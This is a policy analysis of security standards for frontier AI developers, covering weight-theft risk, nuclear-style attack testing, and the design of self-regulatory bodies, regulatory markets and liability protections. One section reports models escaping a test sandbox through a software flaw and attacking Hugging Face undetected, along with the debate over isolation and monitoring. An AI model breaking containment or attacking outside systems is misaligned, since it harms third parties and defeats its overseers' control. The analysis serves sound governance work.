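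Even an honest developer could not use its record to prove that it is safe from rare attacks. Suppose a standard allowed each developer a 1% chance of theft per year, and five developers went ten years without one. If the true risk were 2% a year, they would still have about a 36% chance of that record. To be 95% confident that the risk was no more than 1%, a regulator would need about 300 developer-years without a theft, or 60 years with five developers. It would also need to be certain it had heard of every theft.

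Mock attacks produce evidence sooner, but only limited evidence. If a team failed in all ten attempts, its true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26%, at the same level of confidence. This figure also applies only to that team, not to a foreign intelligence service that could spend years recruiting an employee or save an unknown software flaw for this one target.

### How nuclear plants test against a stated attacker

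The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has dealt with this problem for decades, because attacks on nuclear plants are also rare and potentially disastrous. It defines a "design-basis threat", the attacker a plant must be able to defeat. Its published rule describes a well-trained group, willing to kill or be killed, which may have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicles and help from someone inside the plant. The rule has included cyberattacks since 2007. The NRC keeps the number of attackers and the details of their weapons secret.

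Plants must then test their defenses in "force-on-force" exercises at least once every three years, a requirement Congress set in 2005. A mock attack team with laser weapons tries to reach and destroy the equipment that keeps the reactor safe, while the plant's guards try to stop it. In earlier exercises, from 1991 to 2001, mock attackers exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half the plants tested. Inspectors who only read the security plans would probably have missed many of these weaknesses.

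In addition to exercises, the NRC requires each plant to follow a security plan that the agency has approved, and a 2009 rule set a minimum of ten armed responders. Its system therefore combines a prescribed minimum and a management-based duty with a test of results.

The industry has tried to influence the definition of the attacker. When the NRC revised it after the September 2001 attacks, plant operators objected to some of the weapons its staff wanted to include, partly because of the cost. Some of the staff's later changes matched these objections. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2006 that the process had created the appearance of industry influence, though it did not claim to have proved it. The industry also gained a role in the test when its trade association hired the security company Wackenhut in 2004 to supply the mock attackers, although Wackenhut already guarded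 about half the plants.

The NRC does not require nuclear plants to defend against an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government, because national defence is the government's job. An AI standard that copied this exemption would leave out the attackers US officials worry about most. If the standard dropped the exemption, private companies would have to withstand intelligence services, which they probably could not do without the government's help.

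### What existing standards omit

A legislature that preferred prescribed controls could borrow them from existing security standards. In *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the think tank Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used standards, including NIST's catalogue of controls and the international standard ISO 27001, with the needs of a single-owner data centre dedicated to training frontier models. It found that the standards remain a good foundation but were not designed for AI training.

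| Area | What the standards miss |
|---|---|
| Network traffic | They focus on traffic entering and leaving the building, but training moves vast amounts of data between machines inside it |
| Management network | This network controls the firmware and operation of every machine, so one break-in can spread across all of them |
| Hardware | A few companies supply the specialised equipment, which gives buyers little power to demand better security |
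| Checkpoints | These saved copies let a long training run resume after a fault, but each is also a portable copy of the model |
| Detection and response | Ordinary monitoring may be too slow for the volume of data, and stopping to investigate wastes expensive computing time |
| Physical security | They rarely require protection against signals that leak from equipment, except at classified sites |

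A control can fail because of how it defines what it protects. If a rule covered only "the final weights", a thief could take a checkpoint from the last week of training and get almost the same model. The foundation recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding an "overlay", a supplement that adapts them to AI. This is quicker than writing a new standard and would let auditors keep familiar methods, but every developer would start from the same base and share any mistake in it. The analysis compares documents and does not measure how often attackers exploit each gap. It also leaves out data centres that run models for customers, where the weights may be easier to reach.

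A second analysis, *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), measures the gaps, but its figures are less useful than they look. Five researchers read three AI guidance documents line by line: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a British data protection toolkit and an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. They noted every passage that could weaken security if someone followed it as written, and four industry experts reviewed the results. The researchers scored each of the 136 concerns they found for likelihood (1 to 5) and severity (1 to 4), then used the scores to calculate several indices. By their measure, NIST's framework left 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed, and the British toolkit left 80% of its high-risk concerns unresolved.

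The researchers agreed closely, which suggests that they applied their method consistently. But the likelihood scores are opinions that the study did not compare with actual break-ins, so reporting them to two decimal places gives a false impression of precision. The three documents were also poor candidates for a security audit. The researchers acknowledge that the British and European ones were written for other purposes, and say they are mainly criticising companies that treat such guidance as proof of security. An earlier audit cited in the study, by Stevens and colleagues in 2020, is more relevant to a mandate because it examined security standards that organisations had to follow. It found 148 problems in three of them, including vague requirements and missing provisions for monitoring.

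The 2025 study recommends more specific and prescriptive rules. These would help companies that fail because they do not know what to do, but the Foundation for American Innovation's findings suggest this remedy is limited. NIST's catalogue of controls is already very specific, yet it omits much of what AI training needs.

### EFF's case for established practice

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, thinks lawmakers should begin with what security engineers already know. Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, argued on 17 September that new legislation should address the risks shown by the summer's incidents. They read the incident reports as showing that long-established practices, such as stronger sandboxing and monitoring, could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face or reduced the damage. McKinney and Python (2026), in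 *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, added in November that developers had not noticed most of the incidents until long afterwards. The systems breached included the website of Australia's healthcare system.

EFF's argument is strongest on monitoring. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* reports that OpenAI did not know its models had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face announced the break-in. The evidence on isolation is less clear, because OpenAI had sealed the test environment except for Artifactory, the software tool whose flaw let the models out. Junade Ali, a security expert, told the Washington Examiner in *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* that an agent built for hacking had been given indirect access to the internet. A law that required only "isolation" might not have helped, since OpenAI could have claimed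 it already complied.

A stricter rule, disconnecting models capable of cyberattacks from the internet by default, would have blocked that route. In an open letter, 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, ask organisations to do this, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). They also want an international body to set containment standards for models that stay connected.

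Others doubt that established practice is enough. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that the world's best scientists and engineers still do not know how to prevent such an incident. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, said the incident had destroyed the premise that existing practices can contain frontier models. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, is closer to EFF, warning that self-serving hype about rogue AI leads regulators to the wrong fixes. The two sides are partly discussing different problems. Nobody can yet guarantee that a model will not try to escape, but a computer with no outside connection will contain it whatever it tries, at least until someone connects the machine or carries a file out.

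A more practical objection is that lists of good practice go out of date. Software companies have isolated their sandboxes for a generation, yet Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported in August that specialists were considering connecting them to the internet. According to The Next Web's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026), security companies argue that tests under unrealistic conditions cannot measure what a model can do. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, had given its agents internet access for the same reason, and it tightened that access after its own incident. If a law passed in July had required complete disconnection, it would have forbidden even the tightened access. The debate does not show that isolation is out of date, though, and companies that sell realistic tests have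 a financial interest in the outcome.

"Best practice" can also become a route for capture. In the American Fintech Council's *Joint Trade Association Letter on AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risk*, trade groups ask the US government to build on industry best practices and to make public bodies install real-time threat detection that uses machine learning on all their systems. Requiring such detection may be good advice, but it would also create a large market for the companies that sell it. IAPS's *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* proposes that either NIST or the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, write a detailed catalogue of controls. The content of the catalogue would depend a good deal on which of them wrote it.

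### Combining a floor, a stated attacker and a test

The forms of standard make up for each other's weaknesses, so a combination is probably better than any one of them. For theft by insiders, a law could prescribe a short list of controls: a register of every copy of the weights (including backups and checkpoints), strong login checks, and activity logs that the people being monitored cannot edit. It could also specify the attacker the developer must resist, for example one employee with the widest access in the company and three months to prepare. An outside team with the same access would then try to steal the weights, on dates unknown to the developer. If the team succeeded, the developer would have to fix the weakness and be tested again.

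The prescribed floor should contain only controls that almost every specialist accepts and that do not depend on one product. EPIC, an American privacy group, suggested a way to choose them when it asked the White House to publish broadly accepted cybersecurity controls promptly and allow more discussion of the disputed ones. A small floor limits how much the developers have in common. Its controls mostly prevent careless mistakes, and the US Air Force's experts thought uniformity was helpful for those. Stating which attacker developers must defend against would stop them from choosing an easy goal, as the EU Code allows. The test would give an inspector evidence about the defences themselves as well as the paperwork.

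As the nuclear record shows, developers would lobby for the standard to assume a weaker attacker, and the public could not easily object if the details were secret. A law could limit this by publishing the type of attacker and the level of access, and keeping only the testers' methods confidential. The minimum set of required controls would also tend to grow, since legislators will want to add one after each incident. An expiry date for each control would force them to reconsider it. The outside team could provide only partial evidence that a developer can withstand foreign intelligence services, so the government would have to share what it knows about how those services break in, and perhaps run some of the tests itself.

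## Should a public agency or an industry body write the standards?

Whatever mix of controls and tests a law adopted, someone would have to choose the controls, describe the attacker and revise both as the threat changed. A federal agency could do this, or developers could do it through their own industry body. Most of the American proposals of 2026 combine the two in a supervised self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded private body that writes binding rules under a public agency's oversight.

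### What RAND found in other industries

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares how the United States enforces security standards outside AI. The RAND researchers count seven regimes, which protect chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear plants, classified information, defence data on contractors' networks, health records and payment cards. They also draw on an eighth, FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies.

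They concluded that a regime needs four elements: leaders with legal authority and enough skilled staff, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or rewards that make compliance worthwhile. Several regimes had trouble with the first. FedRAMP approved services so slowly that some agencies used unapproved ones. The office that enforces the health-records rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose. An agency can also lose its authority if Congress doesn't renew it. The law behind the chemical-plant standards expired in 2023, so the responsible agency can no longer enforce them.

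Verification failed when companies did it themselves. The Defense Department used to let contractors vouch for their own compliance, but 2019 audits of a sample of contractors found basic protections missing, including multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

Mitch and colleagues then sketched four models for AI and rated each one. They rated how well each model *minimises* the burden on industry. The table reverses that rating to show how heavy the burden is.

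| Model | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency sets and enforces standards for all high-risk developers | High | High | High |
| An agency approves developers that want to supply the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| An industry consortium certifies developers that volunteer | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Developers regulate themselves, with government help | Low | Low | Low |

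Under the first approach, Congress would give a new institute in the Commerce Department the power to write the standards. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to plan for attacks by foreign states and let government teams try to break in. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million, with further daily penalties until the company fixed the problem.

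The cases support the compliance ratings best. Some utilities did not fully follow the electricity industry's standards while they were voluntary, and health providers and defence contractors fell short when nobody checked them. The security ratings are mostly judgement, because Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little public data to show which approach protects best and reason instead that an agency with legal power can demand more. Their evidence on burden comes largely from small businesses that struggle with defence contracts, so it is weak evidence about the burden on companies that spend billions of dollars on computing. They also give the consortium their best rating on burden in one place but call its burden "moderate" in another.

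None of the four models is a supervised self-regulatory organisation, although the electricity industry has one. The researchers also did not rate the risk of common-mode failure, but they expect the consortium's rules to be fairly prescriptive and to apply uniformly to every member, which could raise that risk. An industry body could therefore set weaker standards than an agency and still make its members more alike.

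### How FINRA and NERC make rules

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. Thomas (2026) proposed FINRA as a model for AI in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, three months before Hassabis did. The law requires more than 3,000 brokerages to belong to FINRA, and their fees supply most of its $1.3 billion budget. Minor changes to its rules take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. Larger changes go out for public comment first and often take a few months.

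The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) does similar work for the electricity grid under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Congress gave NERC's standards legal force in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

| | FINRA and the SEC | NERC and FERC |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts a rule | FINRA's staff, with advice from committees of brokers | A team made up mostly of industry experts |
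| Who votes on it | A board with 12 public and 10 industry governors | Utilities and other interested parties, by a two-thirds weighted majority, then an independent board |
| Who can reject it | The SEC | FERC, which sends it back |
| Who can order a new rule | The SEC, which can also write one itself | FERC, which can name the subject and set a deadline |
| Who can rewrite it | The SEC | Nobody outside NERC |

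Brokerages elect seven of FINRA's ten industry governors, but they do not vote on ordinary rules. In NERC's system, the companies that will pay for a standard vote on the text. NERC later let its board bypass a failed ballot when FERC has ordered a standard. FERC still can't correct a weak draft itself, so it sends the draft back to the industry that wrote it.

### How quickly NERC's cyber standards improved

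NERC sent FERC its first set of mandatory cybersecurity standards in 2006. FERC approved them in January 2008 but ordered changes, including removing a phrase that let utilities apply "reasonable business judgment" when deciding how to comply. Utilities had to comply in stages, up to 2010.

A larger gap in the standards was that most of the duties applied only to a utility's "critical" assets, and each utility decided which were critical. In April 2009 NERC's chief security officer, Michael Assante, wrote to the industry that only 29% of the power generation companies in a survey had identified at least one critical asset. Companies that identified none were exempt from most of the requirements. NERC eventually replaced this self-assessment with fixed criteria that sort equipment into high, medium and low impact. FERC approved that version in November 2013, and it took effect in July 2016,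 more than eight years after FERC approved the original standards.

Enforcement became stricter over time. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty against one company for 127 violations, though it withheld the company's name. But according to Mitch and colleagues, a federal review that year found that the standards still did not fully cover the practices that a leading standards organisation recommended. The government had not done better with its own cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, which it had left unchanged for more than a decade.

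NERC's industry experts could draft standards much faster, but it took an attack, political attention and a firm order to make them do it. In April 2013, gunmen shot at a substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 transformers. In March 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a physical security standard. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard that November.

An eight-year correction would be far too slow for AI, because developers replace their leading models within months. A supervisor therefore needs the power to set a deadline and to write the rule itself if the deadline passes.

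### The proposals of 2026

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis called for a standards body funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government (*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*). The body would use regularly updated benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for up to 30 days of testing before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Hassabis told Axios that independent experts should hold most of the board seats and that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

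The tests that Hassabis would make compulsory examine what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack. Developers would only be encouraged to adopt "strong internal cybersecurity" and vet key staff, so his proposal would not amount to a mandated AI security standard.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) had proposed a similar body in June and comes closer to a security standard. Each developer would publish and follow its own framework, which would have to cover how it protects unreleased weights. Auditors would check once a year whether the developer had kept to it. Later, the body could adopt common standards and require audits against those. The white paper doesn't make clear how binding the early audits would be, but *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), the Google executive's post announcing it, calls them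 "voluntary".

Google's version could allow capture through its membership test. Either NIST or the new body would write the capability test that decides which developers must join. If the body wrote it, existing members could help decide which of their competitors must join. Google would also let the body draw on industry best practices and on guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association. Google hopes that other countries would automatically accept models the body had verified. That would save developers from repeating tests, but one mistaken US rule could then weaken defences in several countries.

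The Treasury's plan surfaced in the same week as Hassabis's essay. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, says that the new regulator would answer to the SEC and that technology companies and Wall Street firms would jointly set safety standards. Involving banks could limit capture by developers, because a bank that fears cyberattacks has good reason to want model weights well guarded. But the two industries could also agree on weak rules that suit both, and most hospitals and small businesses would not be represented. Bloomberg could not establish who would pay for the regulator, what it would test or how much the SEC would do.

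The administration later drafted an executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the effort lost momentum. An order could have achieved only part of the plan. Thomas (2026) argues in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that only a statute could make membership compulsory and the rules binding. Until Congress passes one, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and shield it from antitrust claims. Federal agencies could then choose to buy only from companies that followed the agreement's standards.

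### Thomas's design and the risk of capture

Thomas's July article is the most detailed of the proposals, and it corrects weaknesses in his April proposal, which would have made the Frontier Model Forum the regulator and given every member company a seat on the board. Under the July version, the members would elect a limited number of industry governors, so that no company could count on having a seat and using it to push rules that mainly hurt its rivals. Independent governors would outnumber the industry governors by two or three.

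A two-seat majority for independent governors is thin. Suppose the board had seven independent and five industry governors, and a rule needed seven votes to pass. If all the developers opposed the rule, they could block it by persuading just one independent governor. With eight independent governors, they would have to persuade two. Developers will often disagree, but they are most likely to vote together against a costly security requirement that falls on all of them.

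Under Thomas's plan, the industry governors would also help choose the independent ones, because a candidate would need a majority of both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors. Thomas wants people whom the industry respects, but this rule would let three of the five industry governors reject anyone with a reputation for strictness. The supervising agency could veto a candidate but could not appoint one. Only the board could remove its members, which would prevent a president from dismissing them for enforcing the rules but would also prevent anyone else outside the board from removing members who failed to enforce them.

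The supervisor's other powers make up for some of this. The agency would control the membership threshold, which removes the conflict of interest in Google's version. The threshold would start at 10²⁶ operations and later become a test of capability. The agency could also request a rule on a stated subject by a deadline and impose its own if the response was inadequate. This combines FERC's power to demand a rule with the SEC's power to write one, and NERC's record suggests that both are necessary.

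The threat to impose a rule works only if the agency could draft a competent one. Thomas would build the supervisor around the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose budget was $15 million a year when the Great American AI Act appeared. He estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. At that price, the centre's whole budget would pay for about 15, while the body it supervised could hire hundreds. An outmatched agency would tend to approve whatever that body submitted, much as NIST once deferred to the NSA on elliptic curves.

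Thomas proposes funding the private body through a levy on companies that provide computing power, with upper and lower limits in the statute. If customers spent $200 billion a year on the computing covered by the levy (an invented figure), a rate of 0.1% would raise $200 million. No single developer could threaten to withhold its contribution. But the body would still depend on the industry's money, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell much of the computing and also build AI models. The levy would weaken their influence mainly by making payment automatic.

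There is also a constitutional reason to give the supervising agency final authority over the standards. American courts restrict Congress's power to hand lawmaking to private parties. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against the private body that Congress had created to regulate horse racing, because the supervising agency could not change the body's rules. Congress gave the agency that power within weeks. An AI standards body with a weak supervisor would be open to the same challenge, and a developer that disliked a security rule would have a strong incentive to bring it.

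### Would competitors police a flaw they share?

Thomas expects rivalry between developers to help with enforcement. Complying with any rule costs some developers more than others, so at least one company will usually want the rule enforced. This argument is plausible for a control that one developer has adopted and another has skipped.

Rivalry among members fails as a safeguard when they all share a weakness, so it protects least against the kind of flaw that could defeat them all. If every developer exempted routine backups from its approval system, none would gain by having inspectors look at backups, and each would face the same expense afterwards. The companies might also be unaware of the problem, as Irregular's clients were before the summer of 2026.

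Other features of the design could add to the overlap. A single body would write one set of rules and run one set of tests. Thomas would also require certain "safety officers" inside the companies to hold the body's licence and would bring them together in a standing committee. The committee could spread a warning quickly, and the licence might help officers resist pressure from their employers. But people who train for the same licence and meet regularly are likely to share assumptions about what an attacker will try.

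This can happen without regulatory capture. A board with no ties to any company could sincerely decide that one type of access control was best and require it everywhere. The stronger the board's legal powers, the more completely the industry would comply.

### The CFR design: keeping the money apart

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept the FINRA model but would divide its work into three jobs, each done by a separate organisation with its own funding. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

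| Job | Who would pay | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Define what "safe" and "tested" mean | Only sources outside the AI industry | Not specified |
| Build shared testing tools | AI companies | An engineering body such as MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks |
| Evaluate the models | Not specified | Research and civil rights organisations, such as RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology |

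This is a stronger defence against financial pressure than Thomas's levy, because the people who write the specifications would receive nothing from the companies they bind. They would need other funding, and neutral funding is harder to find than it may seem. RAND's governance report relied partly on gifts from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. RAND states that donors had no influence on its findings, but a rival of Anthropic could still object if the same donors funded a binding standard. Congress could pay instead, but annual appropriations would give legislators and their lobbyists repeated chances to cut the budget.

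The companies would keep some influence through their expertise. Nguyen and colleagues expect them to lend engineers to build the testing tools, and choosing what a tool measures can weaken a specification even if nobody in the industry wrote it. Nguyen and colleagues also say less than Thomas about legal power. They do not explain who could compel a developer to follow a specification, or who would step in if the specification was poor.

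Another of their proposals would put model access and multi-year funding into the same agreement, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either. Companies now decide release by release what outside evaluators may see, so a developer that dislikes a finding can offer less access next time without breaking any promise. For security, the agreement would also have to cover the systems that store the weights, because an evaluator who can only query a model cannot find out who is able to copy it.

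The design could both reduce and increase the risk of common-mode failure. Several evaluators with different backgrounds are more likely than one to notice a mistaken assumption. But they would all use the same testing tools to make their results comparable, so a fault in those tools could mislead all of them at once. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. An intruder there could reach several developers' models without breaking into the developers' own systems.

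They propose tiered disclosure to address the secrecy problem. The public would see unclassified ratings, each developer would receive confidential findings about its own systems, and only cleared officials would see details of dangerous capabilities. A small group in the intelligence agencies would help evaluators design realistic tests but would not write them. If the same system were applied to weight security, the public could learn whether a company had met the standard without thieves learning where it was weak. Someone would still need to compare the confidential findings across companies to detect a vulnerability they all shared, because each developer would see only its own.

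### The case for direct public control

Critics of the private model point to FINRA itself. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) recounts Senator Elizabeth Warren's complaints that FINRA favours the brokerages that fund it. Its former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. When FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none in the first year, although a consulting firm identified at least 13 that seemed to qualify. That firm works on securities lawsuits, so it has an interest in finding fault, but the other complaints also suggest that FINRA is too lenient.

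A public agency is easier to hold to account than an industry body. It normally has to publish a draft rule, consider the comments and defend its reasons in court, and citizens can request its documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which does not cover FINRA. Intelligence services can also more readily share what they know about foreign spies with an agency than with a private board. Kahn quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who criticised Hassabis's plan for being voluntary at first and called for a clear path to binding rules. An agency with a statutory mandate could issue binding rules from the start.

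Thomas answers that a direct regulator could in theory have the same advantages as a private one, including industry funding and freedom from civil-service pay scales, but that Congress has never granted them. The claim about Congress is too broad. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that supervises national banks, is funded by fees from those banks and sets its own pay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses. Thomas is more convincing about how much regulators pay, since none pays its engineers $1 million a year.

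The banking agency can also attach conditions to the federal charter that a national bank needs to operate, and it can send examiners to work inside the largest banks. Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter proposal would introduce a similar power for AI. A charter could cover the whole company, including contractors' accounts and research computers that a pre-release test of one model would not examine. Its value for security would depend on the conditions, which someone would still have to write. The threat to revoke a charter may also be too drastic to use against a company whose models hospitals and banks rely on.

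Banking also shows that public control does not prevent capture. Until 2011 a lender could choose between two federal charters with different supervisors, and both supervisors depended on fees from the lenders they supervised. In 2007 Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, moved to the supervisor with a reputation for being more lenient. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished that supervisor. An AI law that created a single chartering agency would avoid this competition for fees.

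Politics is the harder problem. According to Thomas, the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so any federal supervisor will follow the party in power. Kahn reports that the administration replaced its first choice of director for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that the next one, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. An agency this unstable would struggle to revise a security standard on schedule, and a developer that had quarrelled with the White House could reasonably doubt that the agency would treat it fairly.

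Having a public agency write the standards doesn't protect against a shared mistake either. NIST was slow to drop forced password changes from its catalogue of controls, as was the card industry from its private standard.

### Dividing the work

A public agency should choose which attacker the standards must defend against. That choice determines how much risk of theft the country will accept, and it depends on secret knowledge of what foreign services can do. Developers should supply evidence about cost and feasibility, but they should not vote on the choice, because they would then be deciding how hard their own test will be.

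A body that includes the industry's engineers is better suited to drafting the controls, provided that it publishes its drafts and explains its changes. The agency should be able to reject the result, set a deadline and write its own version, and it needs enough engineers of its own to make those powers credible. If Congress won't fund them, a weak agency would be overseeing a powerful private board, which would be close to self-regulation with the force of law.

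Either arrangement has one advantage over separate company plans, because a supervisor that reads every plan can find out which developers use the same login service or monitoring product. A developer seldom knows what its rivals use. Before approving a control, the supervisor could ask how many developers would use the same product to implement it. The answers would reveal the industry's common weaknesses, so the supervisor would have to guard them at least as well as the developers guard their model weights.

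## Who should check compliance, and who should pay for it?

A supervisor can't tell whether developers follow their security plans just by reading the plans, so somebody has to visit the data centres, test the controls and report the results. The choice of assessor affects the risk of capture, because an assessor whose income depends on a developer has a reason to be lenient. It also affects the risk of common-mode failure, because an assessor that works for every developer will tend to overlook the same things at each, as Irregular did when it left its tests connected to the internet.

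### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license several competing private regulators and require each AI company to buy its regulation from one of them. The government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Each regulator would choose its own methods, and could write rules, monitor its clients and fine them. Companies could switch regulators, and the government could revoke the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the outcome. A FINRA-style body has no such competition, because every company must join the same one.

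The proposal should produce more varied checks than a single inspectorate would. In one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, seven regulators check whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups. Three examine the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one convenes jury-like panels. For model weights, one regulator might stage break-ins and another might install its own monitoring equipment. A weakness that staged break-ins failed to reveal would then persist only at developers that used the first regulator.

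Developers might choose the most lenient regulator, as Countrywide did when it changed its banking charter. Hadfield and Clark answer that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, since any that missed the government's target would lose its licence. This is a good answer for self-driving cars, because governments can count accidents. It is much weaker for the theft of model weights, which is rare and hard to notice. A lenient regulator could have as clean a record as a strict one for years, and would probably be cheaper.

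Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help their clients cheat, and that the scheme depends on governments paying for proper oversight. They hope regulators will expose each other's cheating to win customers. But a regulator would seldom see inside the systems of a developer that had hired its competitor.

They also warn that a market may not work if only two or three companies build a type of AI, and there are not many more frontier developers than that. One of their remedies is to limit each regulator's market share. With five developers and a limit of 40%, no regulator could have more than two clients, so there would have to be at least three regulators, and none could pass a blind spot on to more than two developers. This would reduce the risk of common-mode failure, but it would increase the risk of capture, because a regulator with two similar clients would lose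 half its income if one left and so would have a strong reason to keep both happy.

### What should the government reward?

Governments could try to make leniency unprofitable. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to compare two ways of paying private regulators. In the model, each regulator chooses whether to be thorough or careless. Being thorough costs one unit more and, in the main example, gives the regulator a 60% chance of detecting an unsafe company, while a careless regulator detects nothing. Companies see this choice before deciding how to behave. Some are always safe and some are always unsafe, but the most important type is safe only when its regulator is thorough.

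The first payment rule gives a regulator a bounty of 1.2 units for catching an unsafe company. The second, which Bova and colleagues call a "vigilant incentive", pays every regulator 1.2 units but takes the money back if the regulator misses unsafe behaviour. The table shows what each kind of regulator earns from companies that are safe only under thorough regulation.

| Payment rule | Thorough regulator | Careless regulator |
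|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1, because the companies behave and there is nobody to catch | 0 |
| Vigilant incentive | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 0, because the government takes the payment back |

A thorough regulator loses money under the bounty because it deters unsafe behaviour. Bova and colleagues simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tended to copy their more successful peers. They focused on cases where society would want companies to be safe but competition rewards them for cutting corners. Under the bounty, the regulators ended up careless and the companies unsafe. Under the vigilant incentive, many regulators became thorough, though some became careless again once companies were behaving well.

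The vigilant incentive works poorly against companies that are unsafe whatever the regulator does. The regulator then keeps its payment only if it catches both of two competing companies, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. On average it would earn 1.2 × 0.36 − 1, or about −0.57, so it would do better to be careless. A larger payment would fix this, but Bova and colleagues found that overpaying leads regulators to slow companies even where the risk is low.

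A bigger problem for AI security is that the model assumes the government always discovers what a regulator missed. If the government discovered only one miss in ten, a careless regulator would keep its payment nine times out of ten, and the payment would have to exceed ten units, instead of one, to make thoroughness worthwhile. Governments might well discover fewer than one in ten weaknesses in the protection of model weights, since most weaknesses never lead to a known theft.

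Bova and colleagues state that they neither model regulatory capture nor claim to solve it. They think a market with many regulators would resist capture better than a single agency, because a company would find it harder to collude with most of them. But their model assigns companies to regulators, so it leaves out the danger that companies will shop for a lenient one. Bova and colleagues themselves expect companies to pay more to regulators they believe will judge them favourably.

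### Ball's offer of legal protection

Hadfield and Clark would force companies to hire a private regulator. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) would instead offer them legal protection for joining voluntarily. A government commission would license several private bodies, which would write security and safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that joined and passed its audit could not be sued for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

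Ball compares AI to the telephone network. Victims of phone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks AI developers likewise should not have to pay for all the harm their customers cause with a general-purpose technology. He also worries that judges and juries with no technical expertise would otherwise write the first standards for AI, one unusual case at a time.

Supporters of liability want the opposite. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that AI developers should face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they took reasonable care. The disagreement matters most for precautions that a standard omits. A developer that had to pay for damage to outsiders would have a reason to take them, while a certified developer with full protection from liability would not. Ball suggests weaker forms of protection that would keep some of this incentive. For example,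 protection could end when damage exceeded $500 million, or certification could create only a presumption of reasonable care that a victim could try to disprove.

Ball's proposal leaves unclear how far the protection would cover stolen weights. His outline applies it to "misuse by others", which could include a thief, but he later limits it to misuse by users. He would keep developers liable if a model escaped and did harm by itself. Legislators who adopted the idea should explicitly exclude theft from the protection, because a developer can do far more to stop a thief than to control every customer. The exclusion might change behaviour only slightly, though, since victims of a cyberattack will often be unable to prove which model the attackers used.

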